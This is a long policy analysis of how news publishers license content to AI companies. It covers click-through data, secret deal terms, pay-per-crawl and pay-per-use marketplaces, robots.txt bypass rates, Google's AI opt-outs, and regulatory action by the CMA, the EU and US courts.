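According to TollBit, the click-through rate on sites with AI licensing deals fell from 8.8 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.33 percent in the fourth. On sites without deals, it fell from 0.8 percent in the second quarter to 0.27 percent in the fourth. The gap shrank from 8 percentage points to about 1, which is the comparison that best fits Radsch's wording. But "shrank" would be a better word than "evaporated", because publishers with deals were still getting almost five times the rate of the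 others, compared with eleven times at the start. The starting figures also come from different quarters, so TollBit's published numbers don't show how big the gap was at any one time early in the year.

The extra visits that came with a deal were never worth much money. At $10 in advertising per thousand visits, a million fetches would have earned a publisher with a deal $880 at the early rate and $133 at the later one. A publisher without a deal would now earn $27. The licensing fee is worth far more than the links. People Inc. would need about 120 billion fetches a year at the later rate to match its $16 million annual fee.

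It is also unclear how much of the fall came from readers clicking less. TollBit counts clicks per scrape, as Digiday's *From hype to reality* explains, so the rate, like the crawl-to-referral ratio, worsens when AI companies fetch more pages. AI scraping on TollBit's sites grew by about 55 percent between the second and fourth quarters. With a constant number of clicks, that growth would have cut the rate on sites without deals from 0.8 to about 0.52 percent. The actual rate was half of that, which implies that clicks also halved. That is hard to reconcile with AI tools' share of publishers' referrals, which rose slightly over the same period, from 0.102 to 0.12 percent. A change in the sites TollBit measured might explain the discrepancy.

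The remaining fivefold difference doesn't show that deals bring in readers. AI companies mostly sign with famous publishers, and readers may be more likely to click a link to a name they know. Deals also often give the AI company a direct feed, and articles delivered that way may not be recorded as scrapes on the publisher's site, although the resulting clicks are still counted. Fewer recorded scrapes would raise the publisher's rate of clicks per scrape even if it got no more visitors.

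A better test would compare the same publisher's click rates before and after it signed a deal. Another would compare click rates from OpenAI and Perplexity for a publisher that has a deal with OpenAI but not with Perplexity. Brand recognition alone can't explain a sixfold decline in click rates during 2025, because well-known newspapers did not lose that much recognition in a year. Something about the AI products, the scraping or TollBit's sample must have changed. Radsch's broader point that a deal doesn't protect a publisher from falling click rates is therefore well supported, but the effect of the deals remains unknown.

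### Secret prices

Unlike sellers in most markets, a publisher negotiating with OpenAI can't find out what similar goods have recently sold for. OpenAI knows the terms of all its roughly 35 contracts, while the publisher knows at most its own.

If two similar newspapers are each worth $3 million a year to an AI company, one might accept $500,000 because it has no other offer, while the other holds out for $2 million. If the first newspaper could see the second's contract, it would ask for more at renewal, and a third newspaper would know roughly what to demand. When both contracts are secret, the two prices can coexist for years without a market price emerging.

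Secrecy can also make publishers expect too much. Purcell says company boards treat News Corp's deal as the going rate when it is an outlier. He cites one count that puts the major AI companies' commitments at roughly $3 billion across some 50 publisher deals, an average of $60 million each. But most of the money goes to a few dozen global brands, and Purcell estimates that a mid-sized independent publisher would get a few hundred thousand dollars a year at best.

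The data company Bright Data publicly lists scraped articles from $250 per 100,000, or a quarter of a cent each. At that rate, Man of Many's entire archive of more than 10,000 articles would be worth about $25. Purcell calls this price the floor from which every negotiation starts. It doesn't include the publisher's permission, so a buyer worried about lawsuits should pay considerably more for a licence. But a cheap substitute weakens the publisher's bargaining position, particularly when the publisher can't reliably block scrapers. TollBit found that 30 percent of AI scrapes in the fourth quarter of 2025 violated explicit robots.txt instructions.

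Compulsory disclosure, one of the remedies Radsch and Montoya propose, would achieve little if it covered only the sums. News Corp's $250 million deal covers newspapers on three continents for five years, is paid partly in credits, and excludes some businesses. A local editor could not work out a price per article from the total. Common contract terms would make prices easier to compare, and a coalition of publishers called SPUR is trying to agree on standards for AI deals. Its new members include the New York Times (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*).

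The institute objected to secret deals before the AI licensing market existed, and its original concern was conflict of interest rather than prices. The Open Markets Institute (2022) demanded that newspapers disclose what Facebook had paid them for news three years earlier, because the public relies on those newspapers to cover Facebook critically. A newspaper has the same conflict of interest when it reports on an AI company that pays it, and disclosure would help readers judge the coverage whatever its effect on prices.

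There is a reasonable case for leaving contracts private. Content varies, and negotiation lets Wiley sell old books once while Reach charges for continuing use. The Times' chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, wants control over how a partner uses the newspaper's work, and a publisher can insist on that control more easily in its own contract than under a standard licence. Secrecy may also raise some prices, because an AI company can pay one publisher generously without every other publisher demanding the same. Published prices, by contrast, could help the few large buyers settle on the same low offer.

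These advantages go mainly to publishers that can get AI companies to negotiate. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, argues that publishers still lack leverage even though a market for content used in AI answers is forming. Private contracts can also harm competition among AI companies. The economist Christian Peukert argues in ProMarket (2025) that if each licence is a separate deal, only a few large AI companies will be able to afford high-quality data. He recommends standardised access instead.

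Direct deals are also hard to extend to every publisher, because each one needs a separate contract with each AI company. A thousand publishers and twenty AI companies would need 20,000 contracts, and most of those publishers' content would be worth less to the AI company than the cost of the lawyers' time. Radsch told The Capitol Forum that even OpenAI has only a couple of people making deals with publishers.

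## Marketplaces that sell access to AI companies

A marketplace reduces the number of contracts that publishers and AI companies have to sign. If a thousand publishers and twenty AI companies each sign one agreement with the same marketplace, they need 1,020 contracts instead of 20,000 direct ones. Briefly's extract from a Digiday article lists TollBit, Dappier, ProRata, Snowflake, Factiva, Cloudflare, Microsoft and Amazon among the major players. The marketplaces differ mainly in what triggers a payment. Some charge the AI company when its crawler fetches a page, and others charge when its product uses the page in an answer.

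### Payment for each page fetched

TollBit puts a toll in front of the page. Davies, in *Media Briefing*, described the process in mid-2025:

1. An AI company's crawler requests an article from a publisher's site.
2. The site redirects the crawler to TollBit's platform instead of returning the article.
3. TollBit shows the crawler a fee for that page, which the publisher has set.
4. If the AI company pays, the crawler gets the article and TollBit has a record of the sale.

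The publisher can set different rates for different crawlers. For example, it might charge a crawler that collects training data more than one that fetches the page for a single answer.

Cloudflare launched a similar service, Pay Per Crawl, in the summer of 2025. Cloudflare's network already receives every request to its customers' sites, so it can charge a crawler without redirecting it. According to The Kashmir Monitor, the publisher and the AI company both needed Cloudflare accounts, and each set the rate at which it would sell or buy. Cloudflare is the "merchant of record", meaning it bills the AI company and passes the money to the publisher.

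*Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) introduces a newer Cloudflare product for AI agents that buy as they go. The tool, whose waiting list opened in July, can charge for any web page or dataset behind Cloudflare's network. Buyers pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold the value of an ordinary currency, through an open protocol called x402. The server answers the agent's first request with a price and the web's "Payment Required" code, 402, which gives the protocol its name. The agent then repeats the request with a payment attached.

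All these systems count fetches, which is easy, but the count is a poor measure of how much an AI company gains from a page. Anthony Katsur, who runs the advertising standards body IAB Tech Lab, told Davies that one crawl could be used to answer 10,000 or even 50,000 queries. If a publisher charged one cent for a fetch used to answer 10,000 queries, it would earn a ten-thousandth of a cent per query.

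How often an AI company has to pay for an article depends on how long it keeps a copy. In tests by TollBit in the second quarter of 2025, Gemini kept a fetched copy for 15 minutes, ChatGPT for 30 minutes and Claude for at least 16 days. If each service kept one copy for all its users, ChatGPT would fetch a popular article at most 1,440 times in a 30-day month, and Claude at most twice. At one cent per fetch, the publisher would get up to $14.40 from ChatGPT and two cents from Claude, however many people asked about the article.

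Charging per fetch also gives AI companies a reason to fetch less. Paul Bannister of Raptive, the advertising company behind the $2 billion forecast, told Davies that this was "sort of a good outcome" but didn't solve the problem. In *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy describes a Cloudflare research programme that would help crawlers fetch less by telling AI search services which pages have changed. More than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't. Skipping those pages would reduce websites' server costs, but a publisher paid by the fetch could lose more than half of that income if paying crawlers fetch unchanged pages as often as well-behaved bots do in general.

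### Payment for each use

ProRata runs its own answer engine. Davies says it pays publishers half of everything it earns each month, split according to how often their content contributes to answers. If the engine earns $100,000 in a month and ProRata's software credits a newspaper with 2 percent of the content used, the newspaper gets 2 percent of the publishers' $50,000, or $1,000. The newspaper doesn't set a price, and its income depends on how ProRata attributes content and how many people use a small company's product.

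Cloudflare has also been moving from payment per fetch to payment per use. Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value", partly because an AI company may crawl a page repeatedly and never use it. In one experiment, the search company Ceramic.ai pays publishers whenever their content appears in its results. Publishers also get a report of the queries that led to their pages and the pages' average position in the results. You.com, another AI search company, is testing a system in which agents pay on demand for individual pieces of premium content.

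The broader service went into beta on September 30, 2026. As Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) explains, AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare handles billing and payouts.

Paying per use is fairer than paying per fetch, but it gives the buyer more control. Under Pay Per Crawl, the publisher set a price and Cloudflare could count the fetches itself. Under the new arrangement, Conroy writes, organisations "can bring their payment models" to publishers across Cloudflare's network. The AI company also counts the uses. A publisher that dislikes the terms can stay out, but if it joins, it has little way of detecting an undercount. Cloudflare might notice if a buyer fetched an article a thousand times and reported no uses, but it can't see whether a single fetch was used in one answer or ten thousand.

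### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft runs the Publisher Content Marketplace and has been a buyer there from the start, because its assistant Copilot needs content. Other AI companies can buy there too. Publishers offer their work on stated terms, and Microsoft pays when it retrieves a piece. According to Business Report's *Inside the AI content marketplace boom*, a February 2026 summary of a Wall Street Journal article, marketplaces of this kind let publishers set terms based on factors such as the content's freshness or type.

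It is hard to judge how well this works for publishers. Radsch (2026) writes in *AI and the Future of Independent Journalism* that the pilot was to include only selected American publishers at first, and that Microsoft had not disclosed details of the marketplace. Radsch asked for more information but received answers only on background.

Even less is public about Amazon's plans. According to the Journal's article, Amazon was helping to build a marketplace in February. On May 5 Radsch told The Capitol Forum only that "we understand Amazon is getting into this space". That month, the AdExchanger column *On Neutral Ground* described Amazon as having already entered the business. None of these accounts gives Amazon's prices or the share it would keep.

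### Take rates and the number of buyers

The take rate is the share of each payment that a marketplace keeps. Radsch told The Capitol Forum that TollBit charges publishers nothing and ProRata keeps 50 percent. Cloudflare appears set to take 30 percent, according to Radsch's May paper, which cites remarks by Matthew Prince on a podcast and two people with direct knowledge. A Cloudflare spokesperson would not disclose the rate.

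Radsch compares 30 percent with the commissions of Apple's and Google's app stores and says courts have found such levels similar to monopoly rents. The comparison is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that Cloudflare is charging a monopoly price. A publisher can try TollBit instead, whereas app developers had few practical ways to reach phone users outside those stores. ProRata's half has to cover the cost of running an answer engine, so ProRata is closer to Spotify, another of Radsch's examples, than to an app store.

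A zero rate can still cost the publisher money if the marketplace charges the AI company a fee instead, because the buyer will care about the total price. Suppose the AI company will pay at most one cent per page and the marketplace adds a 20 percent fee. The publisher can then charge only about 0.83 cents, as if the marketplace had kept 17 percent of the one cent.

The table below shows what a publisher would receive if each buyer paid for 200,000 fetches at one cent each. It includes the 15 percent rate for comparison. The 50 percent row applies ProRata's share to a sale of fetches, although ProRata doesn't sell fetches.

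| Take rate | One buyer | Two buyers | Five buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 |
| 15% | $1,700 | $3,400 | $8,500 |
| 30% | $1,400 | $2,800 | $7,000 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |

With one buyer, cutting the take rate from 50 percent to zero earns the publisher another $1,000, while going from one buyer to five at the 50 percent rate earns it another $4,000. A publisher would earn more in a marketplace that keeps half and has five buyers than in one that takes no cut and has two. Several buyers may also bid up the price, which the table doesn't include.

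Publishers would therefore be right to accept a high take rate from a marketplace that brings enough customers. A marketplace could keep its rate high if it has buyers that no competitor can offer, and Microsoft brings its own demand for content.

Even $2,000 would require a fairly large site. At the end of 2025, the sites that TollBit tracks had one AI visit for every 31 human visits, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. At that ratio, a site with 200,000 AI visits would have 6.2 million human visits and earn $62,000 from them if advertising brings in $10 per thousand. Charging one cent for every AI visit would add $2,000, or about 3 percent. That percentage could grow quickly, since the sites had one AI visit for every 200 human visits at the start of the year.

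### Why sellers must be able to refuse

An AI company won't pay much for a page that its crawler can scrape for free. Several startups told Radsch that it would be hard to create a working market while content remains freely available and companies ignore robots.txt. Bannister puts "friction", meaning obstacles to unpaid scraping, first among the conditions for a market in AI licences.

Publishers' ability to block scrapers matters because tolls compete with cheaper scraped articles. Bright Data lists scraped articles at a quarter of a cent each, so 200,000 cost $500, compared with $2,000 at a toll of one cent per article. A buyer will choose the toll only if permission, lower legal risk and better delivery are worth the extra $1,500. If publishers could reliably stop scrapers, the cheaper option would disappear or become much more expensive.

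Blocking works best for content that has no close substitute. Pachal cites the media analyst Brian Morrissey's view that most content isn't unique enough to command a price. An AI system needs only one enchilada recipe, for example, and it doesn't have to be the best one. A cooking site that blocks crawlers may lose its place to another cooking site. A newspaper that sent the only reporter to a school board meeting has content that is harder to replace, but far fewer people want it.

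### How often crawlers ignore robots.txt

The Open Markets Institute's two bypass rates come from TollBit, which published them on June 11, 2025. The rate rose from 3.3 percent in the fourth quarter of 2024 to 12.9 percent in the first quarter of 2025. The institute dated this increase to "the past six months", but it had happened about a year earlier.

| Period | Figure | What TollBit counted |
|---|---|---|
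| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.3% | Requests by AI bots that bypassed robots.txt |
| First quarter of 2025 | 12.9% | The same |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 13.26% | The same |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 30% | AI scrapes that bypassed explicit robots.txt permissions |
| First half of 2026 | About 15% | AI page fetchers that reached disallowed pages on European sites |

The mistake made the problem look smaller than it was. According to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*, the rate was 30 percent by the fourth quarter of 2025, more than twice the institute's figure.

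PPC Land describes the 15 percent for 2026 as a share of the identified bots that fetch pages to answer users' questions, and it covers only Europe. If TollBit identified 20 such bots and three reached forbidden pages, the figure would be 15 percent whether those three did so once or a million times. The 15 percent therefore doesn't mean that compliance has improved, and the 30 percent is still the latest figure for AI scraping as a whole.

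The disagreement is partly about what counts as a violation. TollBit counts every request for a page that robots.txt disallows, whatever the bot's operator says about its own rules. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User, the bot that opens pages in response to users' questions (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*). It removed its earlier language about compliance in December 2025. Perplexity takes the same position on its equivalent bot, and Google says its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic says all three of its bots respect it.

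ChatGPT-User had a bypass rate of 42 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025. Whether or not robots.txt applies to its requests, ChatGPT gets the article without paying. The rate can also rise without any crawler changing its behaviour, because when more sites forbid a bot, requests that previously broke no rule count as bypasses.

All these figures come from TollBit, which sells a bot paywall. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025), an independent study from Duke University, found that scrapers comply with only some robots.txt directives. That supports the general finding, though not TollBit's exact percentages.

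A publisher can also block bots from its site. Since September 15, 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training crawlers and AI agents from pages with ads on domains that are new to its network. Most of the web is much less protected. Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, reports that the security company DataDome tested 21,491 sites with ten kinds of bot. About 14,000 sites let in all ten, and only about 500 had full protection. DataDome sells such protection, and its sample wasn't limited to publishers.

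Even a publisher that pays for security is at a disadvantage. Toshit Panigrahi, TollBit's chief executive, told Digiday that most sites can use only one security provider because of cost and delay, while AI companies can switch among dozens of scraping tools. Many scrapers also look like human visitors, and a site can't charge a scraper it doesn't recognise.

### Companies that resell scraped pages

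An AI company can scrape a publisher's site itself or buy the content from a firm that collects web pages on a large scale, extracts the text and sells it to many customers. Pachal names Exa, Parallel and Tavily as examples and says their customers include investment firms, advertising agencies and even other publishers. He cites a report by Matthew Scott Goldstein that estimates the size of this business at about $1 billion.

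For comparison, AdExchanger's column estimates that AI companies committed $2.9 billion in licensing fees in 2025. The two figures may cover different periods, since licensing commitments often run for several years. Still, they suggest that buyers are willing to spend large sums on web content. Pachal writes that very little of the resellers' money reaches the newsrooms that produced the content.

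Resellers have a practical advantage over marketplaces because they can offer material from much of the web through one account, while a marketplace can sell only the pages of publishers that have joined. The publisher may also be unable to tell who the final customer is, because the reseller makes the request. TollBit (2026) keeps an index of resellers and notes that many do not follow robots.txt by default. Digiday calls this trade a "black market" competing with the formal one, although some resellers do follow robots.txt, and whether unlicensed copying is lawful is a separate question.

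The trade seems to be growing. Pachal reports that DataDome found a 185 percent rise in scraping in a year. TollBit or Cloudflare could in principle have made every sale that a reseller makes, so the resellers may be more serious competitors for the startups than Microsoft is.

### What buyers were paying for in 2026

There is little public evidence that publishers have earned money through marketplaces. In the July announcement, Conroy named Ceramic.ai and You.com as test buyers and called the project an experiment, but gave no prices or payout totals. Both companies are far smaller than OpenAI or Google, though Conroy calls them "top AI companies". Cloudflare's other new service, the Monetization Gateway, was still in a closed beta in the autumn, according to Southern (2026) in *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*.

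Prince says that OpenAI pays for hints that tell its crawler when pages have changed, as Southern (2026) reported in November in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*. These hints save OpenAI unnecessary fetches but don't license it to use the articles. Prince also said that sites may charge less to agents that explain why they are visiting. Yahoo's agreement with the Internet Licensing Collective is a clearer example of a well-known company paying for content through a shared arrangement.

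Pachal concludes that buyers set the price, and Cloudflare's change of design fits that view. A publisher that asks for one cent earns nothing if no AI company accepts. An AI company that offers a tenth of a cent may find thousands of willing publishers, because they currently get nothing and have already paid for the articles. Being able to name a price helps a publisher little until several buyers want its work and cannot easily get it elsewhere.

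### The startups' case and the threat to them

The startups can still argue that they open the market to AI companies and publishers that direct deals leave out. Radsch told The Capitol Forum that smaller AI companies need licensed data because using unlicensed material is too great a legal risk for them. They also can't promise to cover their customers' legal costs, as Microsoft and Google can, and they don't have large teams to negotiate with publishers. A marketplace can find suppliers for these companies, and it can find buyers that publishers would never have thought of, such as one startup's client that wanted magazine layouts.

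The large companies can also widen access. Small publishers get information about who is crawling their sites, which robots.txt alone doesn't provide. Danielle Coffey, head of the trade group News/Media Alliance, told Radsch that Cloudflare's tools could be "particularly helpful for small and local publishers" without the resources to fight sophisticated crawlers.

Radsch worries that this openness won't last. Online advertising exchanges in the 1990s let local newspapers and bloggers sell space to national brands they could never have reached alone. Google later gained control of that market and, in Radsch's account, reduced the share that publishers received. Radsch thinks large technology companies could now buy the licensing startups, or scare off their investors by offering a marketplace with ready buyers and other services.

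This forecast is plausible, but the institute's phrase "crowding out" omits a benefit of large companies entering the market. An executive quoted in Briefly's extract calls it "a massive shift" that two of the three largest cloud businesses now have a plan to pay for content. If Microsoft and Amazon bring buyers that TollBit could not attract, publishers may earn more even at a higher take rate, at least at first. The risk is that the startups will later be gone and publishers will have nowhere else to sell.

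The startups could also fail without competition from Microsoft. TollBit needs AI companies to pay for access, and they have little reason to do so while scraping remains cheap and hard to stop. Keeping large technology companies out of the marketplace business would protect TollBit from one kind of competitor but would not, by itself, give AI companies a reason to buy.

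## Companies that both use content and run the market for it

Radsch and Montoya's objection to large companies running marketplaces goes beyond the danger to startups. Their main objection is the "double bind", an argument with four steps:

1. AI products reduce visits to publishers' websites.
2. Publishers turn to licensing to replace the lost income.
3. Licensing increasingly runs through the companies whose products reduced the visits.
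4. Those companies therefore set the terms on which publishers get paid.

There is good evidence that AI summaries reduce clicks, and People Inc.'s accounts show a publisher relying more on licensing as its visits fall. But even if licensing ran through the same companies, they could dictate terms only if publishers had nowhere else to sell. In the Brookings essay, Radsch writes that Google and Microsoft get their power from their size, "standardization lock-in" and "data asymmetry" rather than from exclusive contracts, which regulators could easily challenge. Lock-in means a publisher that has fitted its articles and prices to one company's system must do the work again to sell through another. Data asymmetry means a marketplace's owner can see what every buyer pays, while each publisher sees only its own sales.

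The argument is weakest in claiming that the companies that use publishers' content also run the market for it. Google probably takes more readers from publishers than any other AI company, but Radsch's essay doesn't include it among the eight companies it names in the marketplace tier. Microsoft runs a marketplace but has a small share of search. Cloudflare runs one but has no AI product that answers readers' questions. Each company has power over publishers for a different reason.

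### What a publisher can keep from Google

Google's search crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for both ordinary results and AI Overviews. A newspaper can block OpenAI's crawlers and lose very few visitors, but if it blocks Googlebot, it risks losing most of its search readers. Google controls about 85 percent of search traffic, according to Radsch's interview with The Capitol Forum.

Google offers several narrower controls. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now* explains what they do.

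| Control | What it stops | What the publisher gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Noindex | The page appearing anywhere in Google Search | All search visits to that page |
| Nosnippet | Use of the page's text in AI Overviews | The lines of text under its ordinary search link |
| Google-Extended | Training of future Gemini models, and retrieval for the Gemini app | Nothing in search, but AI Overviews can still use the page |
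| Search generative AI control (2026) | Links and retrieval in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features of Discover, Google's news feed | Visits from those features, and possibly some news placements |

Until Google introduced an opt-out, a publisher couldn't leave AI Overviews without damaging its ordinary search listing. In January 2026, Google said in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that it was exploring an opt-out, but that new controls must not make search fragmented or confusing. It began testing the control in June with some British sites, and by July at least one American account had it. In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google promises that opting out will not affect a site's ranking in ordinary results.

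Radsch wrote in an essay published on June 9 that publishers could not opt out without harming their search visibility. That was still true for nearly all of them at the time, but any site with the new control can now opt out without that harm.

Opting out does little for a publisher acting alone. Suppose ten newspapers report the same football transfer and one of them leaves AI Overviews. Google can write its summary from the other nine, and readers still get their answer without clicking. The newspaper that left loses its link in the summary, but little traffic. At the 1 percent click rate the Pew Research Center found, 1,000 searches with a summary would bring about ten visits to all the cited sites combined. If all ten newspapers left, Google would have to find other sources, drop the summary or pay. A newspaper with an exclusive story has more leverage, at least until other sites repeat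 it.

The larger risk of opting out is losing placement in Top Stories, the row of news articles that Google shows for current events. NewzDash, a company that tracks news visibility, found that 15.5 percent of the Top Stories rows it recorded for trending American searches appeared inside an AI Overview. Its founder, John Shehata, expects publishers that opt out to lose those placements. Google hasn't confirmed this, and NewzDash hasn't published its sample size, so publishers can't be sure what they would lose.

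Publishers also can't measure what they would lose by opting out, because Google reports how often a site appears in AI features but not how often anyone clicks. Competition researchers Spencer Cohen and Todd Davies argue that an opt-out would be ineffective because it doesn't protect publishers' businesses or give them a meaningful choice. Davies was a software engineer at Google until 2022. Rahul Jain, whose company helps brands appear in AI answers, thinks opting out would hurt most publishers more than it would help them.

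### Why other AI companies may refuse to pay

Google gets content for free, which gives other AI companies a reason to resist licensing. A competing answer service that fetched 100 million articles a month at one cent each would spend $12 million a year on pages that Google gets for nothing. Its managers could reasonably refuse to pay until Google does, or offer a much lower price.

OpenAI, Amazon and Meta all pay some publishers. Publishers would lose little by blocking these companies, and the threat of being blocked gives the companies a reason to pay that Google mostly lacks. Kelly's log lists a $100 million deal between Google and The New York Times, so Google still buys some licences despite its access to search pages. Free access to content is more likely to lower the price than to prevent a market from forming, though nobody has measured by how much.

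The disadvantage also affects competition between AI companies. When publishers block access to their work, they raise costs for a new answer service but not for Google, so tools that help publishers charge for it may strengthen Google, the largest search company.

### What regulators and courts have done about it

Britain has gone furthest. On June 3, 2026, its competition regulator, the CMA, ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search. Google must also credit publishers with clear links in AI results and let them refuse the use of their content for fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). The CMA expects these requirements to strengthen publishers' position in negotiating deals.

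The order is based on Google's "strategic market status", a designation for companies with substantial and entrenched market power. The regulator doesn't have to prove that such a company broke the law, which makes this route faster than an ordinary monopoly case. Google has nine months to make all the changes. According to Search Engine Journal, most of the requirements on click data start in December 2026, and publishers should be able to exclude individual pages by March 2027. At present, they can only exclude a whole site.

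A later CMA order requires Google to rank businesses fairly in search, including in AI Overviews. That should help publishers that stay in AI Overviews but suspect Google of treating them unfairly. Neither this order nor the earlier one sets a payment for publishers.

The European Commission is investigating whether Google uses publishers' content for AI services without appropriate compensation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* that the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire in July asking whether they planned to use the new opt-out and what would make them use it. The questionnaire also covered Google's decision in May to merge AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience. Publishers that opt out lose more visibility as the AI answer becomes more prominent.

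Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that the groups added evidence in October from the July 22 launch of AI Overviews in France. Fines in the investigation can reach 10 percent of Google's global annual revenue. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* that a French press association has also asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews.

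Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* that the Commission has already fined Google €460 million over nine search services but left AI Overviews out of the decision. That was a separate case under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. The fine was 0.13 percent of the turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which implies turnover of about €354 billion. At that turnover, the maximum fine in the AI investigation would be about €35 billion.

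American publishers have gained less from US courts. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, but in September 2025 he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Radsch told The Capitol Forum that Mehta also failed to see Google's AI access to publishers' pages as part of the same problem.

Both sides have appealed. The government wants to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly finding and argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search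 Appeal*.

Even if the government won on the payments to Apple, publishers would not gain a way to keep their work out of AI summaries. For now, American publishers have the new control mainly because the British regulator pressured Google, which could presumably withdraw it outside Britain.

### Microsoft as buyer and marketplace owner

Microsoft's AI products may take some readers from publishers, but Radsch's figure for Google leaves all other search engines combined with only about 15 percent of search traffic. Microsoft's position is also awkward because it buys content for Copilot in its own marketplace.

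Microsoft earns a commission on articles sold through its marketplace, so higher prices bring it more revenue, but they also raise what it pays for Copilot's articles. It hasn't published its commission, so suppose it keeps 20 percent, Copilot buys $1 million of articles a year, and the other AI companies together buy another $1 million. If prices fall by 10 percent and everyone buys as many articles as before, Microsoft loses $20,000 in commission from the other buyers but pays publishers $80,000 less for Copilot's articles, which leaves it $60,000 better off. At that commission, Microsoft would gain from higher prices only if the other buyers spent more than four times as much as Copilot. At 30 percent, they would have to spend more than about 2.3 times as much.

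Publishers set their own terms in Microsoft's marketplace, so Microsoft can't order a price cut. It could still push prices down by choosing which publishers to admit or by having Copilot retrieve the cheaper of two similar articles. It may also learn what its competitors buy and what they pay. An ordinary buyer can choose the cheaper article too, but it can't decide which publishers to admit or see its competitors' purchases.

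There is no public evidence that Microsoft has abused its position, and a company trying to attract sellers has good reason to treat them well. The conflict would matter more if Microsoft's marketplace became the main place to sell articles, because publishers would then find it hard to leave.

Making the commission public would let publishers check whether Copilot gets a better rate than other buyers. Separating the staff who buy for Copilot from those who can see other companies' purchases would also help.

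### Cloudflare and the default setting

Cloudflare has power over publishers because of its place in the network. In the summer of 2025, it announced that it would stop AI bots from scraping the websites it manages unless their owners gave permission. Previously, AI bots could scrape a site unless its owner objected. The change matters most to small publishers, because a local newspaper with no technical staff may never open the settings page and so would keep whatever default Cloudflare chooses.

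Radsch welcomes the change. In the May paper, Radsch writes that Cloudflare "did in weeks what policymakers have been debating for years".

In September 2025, Cloudflare added its Content Signals Policy, which lets publishers admit search crawlers but refuse training crawlers. It works only if companies report their crawlers' purposes honestly. It is also of limited use against AI Overviews because Google collects the pages for them with its search crawler, so it is much easier for Cloudflare to help a publisher refuse OpenAI than refuse Google.

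Radsch worries that a private company is making rules that a public body should make. Cloudflare decides which bots count as verified, what happens to sites that don't change the default and what technical form a sale must take. A publisher whose site doesn't meet those specifications could be shut out. According to a footnote in the paper, Cloudflare has 82 percent of the market for protection against bots and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a site with requests. That figure depends heavily on how one defines the market, but it suggests that Cloudflare has more power over publishers than its 20 percent share of web traffic would indicate.

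Cloudflare's role doesn't create a double bind in Radsch's sense, because Cloudflare doesn't answer readers' questions and so gains nothing when a chatbot replaces a visit to a newspaper. If it takes a commission, it earns more when publishers sell more, so its interests are closer to theirs than Microsoft's are. The risks for publishers are that the commission is too large and that they lose access if they disagree with Cloudflare. Any powerful middleman poses such risks, whether or not AI takes readers away from publishers.

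### The comparison with online advertising

Radsch expects licensing to follow the course of online advertising, which Google came to control. Three kinds of software take part when a newspaper sells an advertising space to companies that want to reach its readers:

- The newspaper's ad server offers the space for sale. Google's is called DFP.
- An exchange holds an auction while the page loads. Google's is called AdX.
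- Buying tools place bids for advertisers. Google's include AdWords and DV360.

Google ran the auction and supplied tools to both the seller and the buyers. In 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised "a pair of ad tech markets" (Holt, 2026, *Google won't be forced to sell its ad exchange following antitrust ruling*), those for ad exchanges and publishers' ad servers. Radsch's May paper describes the monopoly as covering the buying and selling of nearly all advertisements on independent publications. That is broader than the court's finding, which did not include advertisers' buying tools.

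According to Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, the court found that Google had unlawfully tied AdX to DFP and used dozens of policies to disadvantage competitors. One policy, "Last Look", let AdX see the best competing offer before it bid. If another exchange offered a newspaper $2.00 for an ad space, AdX could win with $2.01 even when its own advertiser would have paid $3.00, and the newspaper would miss out on as much as 99 cents.

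Microsoft's marketplace has the same basic weakness because the company that runs it also trades there and may see other buyers' prices. It would resemble AdX more closely if Copilot bought articles only through the marketplace and Microsoft required publishers to take other services, such as cloud hosting, to join, but nothing public suggests that Microsoft has set it up this way.

The comparison is poor in other ways. A newspaper can sell an advertising space to only one advertiser at a time, so whoever controls the auction can take a sale away from a competitor. But the newspaper can license the same article to Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon on the same day. Google also controlled access to a large group of advertisers that publishers could not easily reach otherwise, whereas the biggest AI companies still buy mostly through direct deals. And Google, whose conduct inspired the comparison,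 doesn't appear to run a licensing marketplace.

The advertising case is more useful as a lesson about timing. The government sued in 2023 and won in 2025, but in September 2026 Brinkema refused to break up the business, calling a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed", quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Google must instead let other exchanges work with DFP on the same terms as AdX, and publishers will no longer have to use AdX to reach AdWords advertisers. These rules last six years, though the government requested fifteen.

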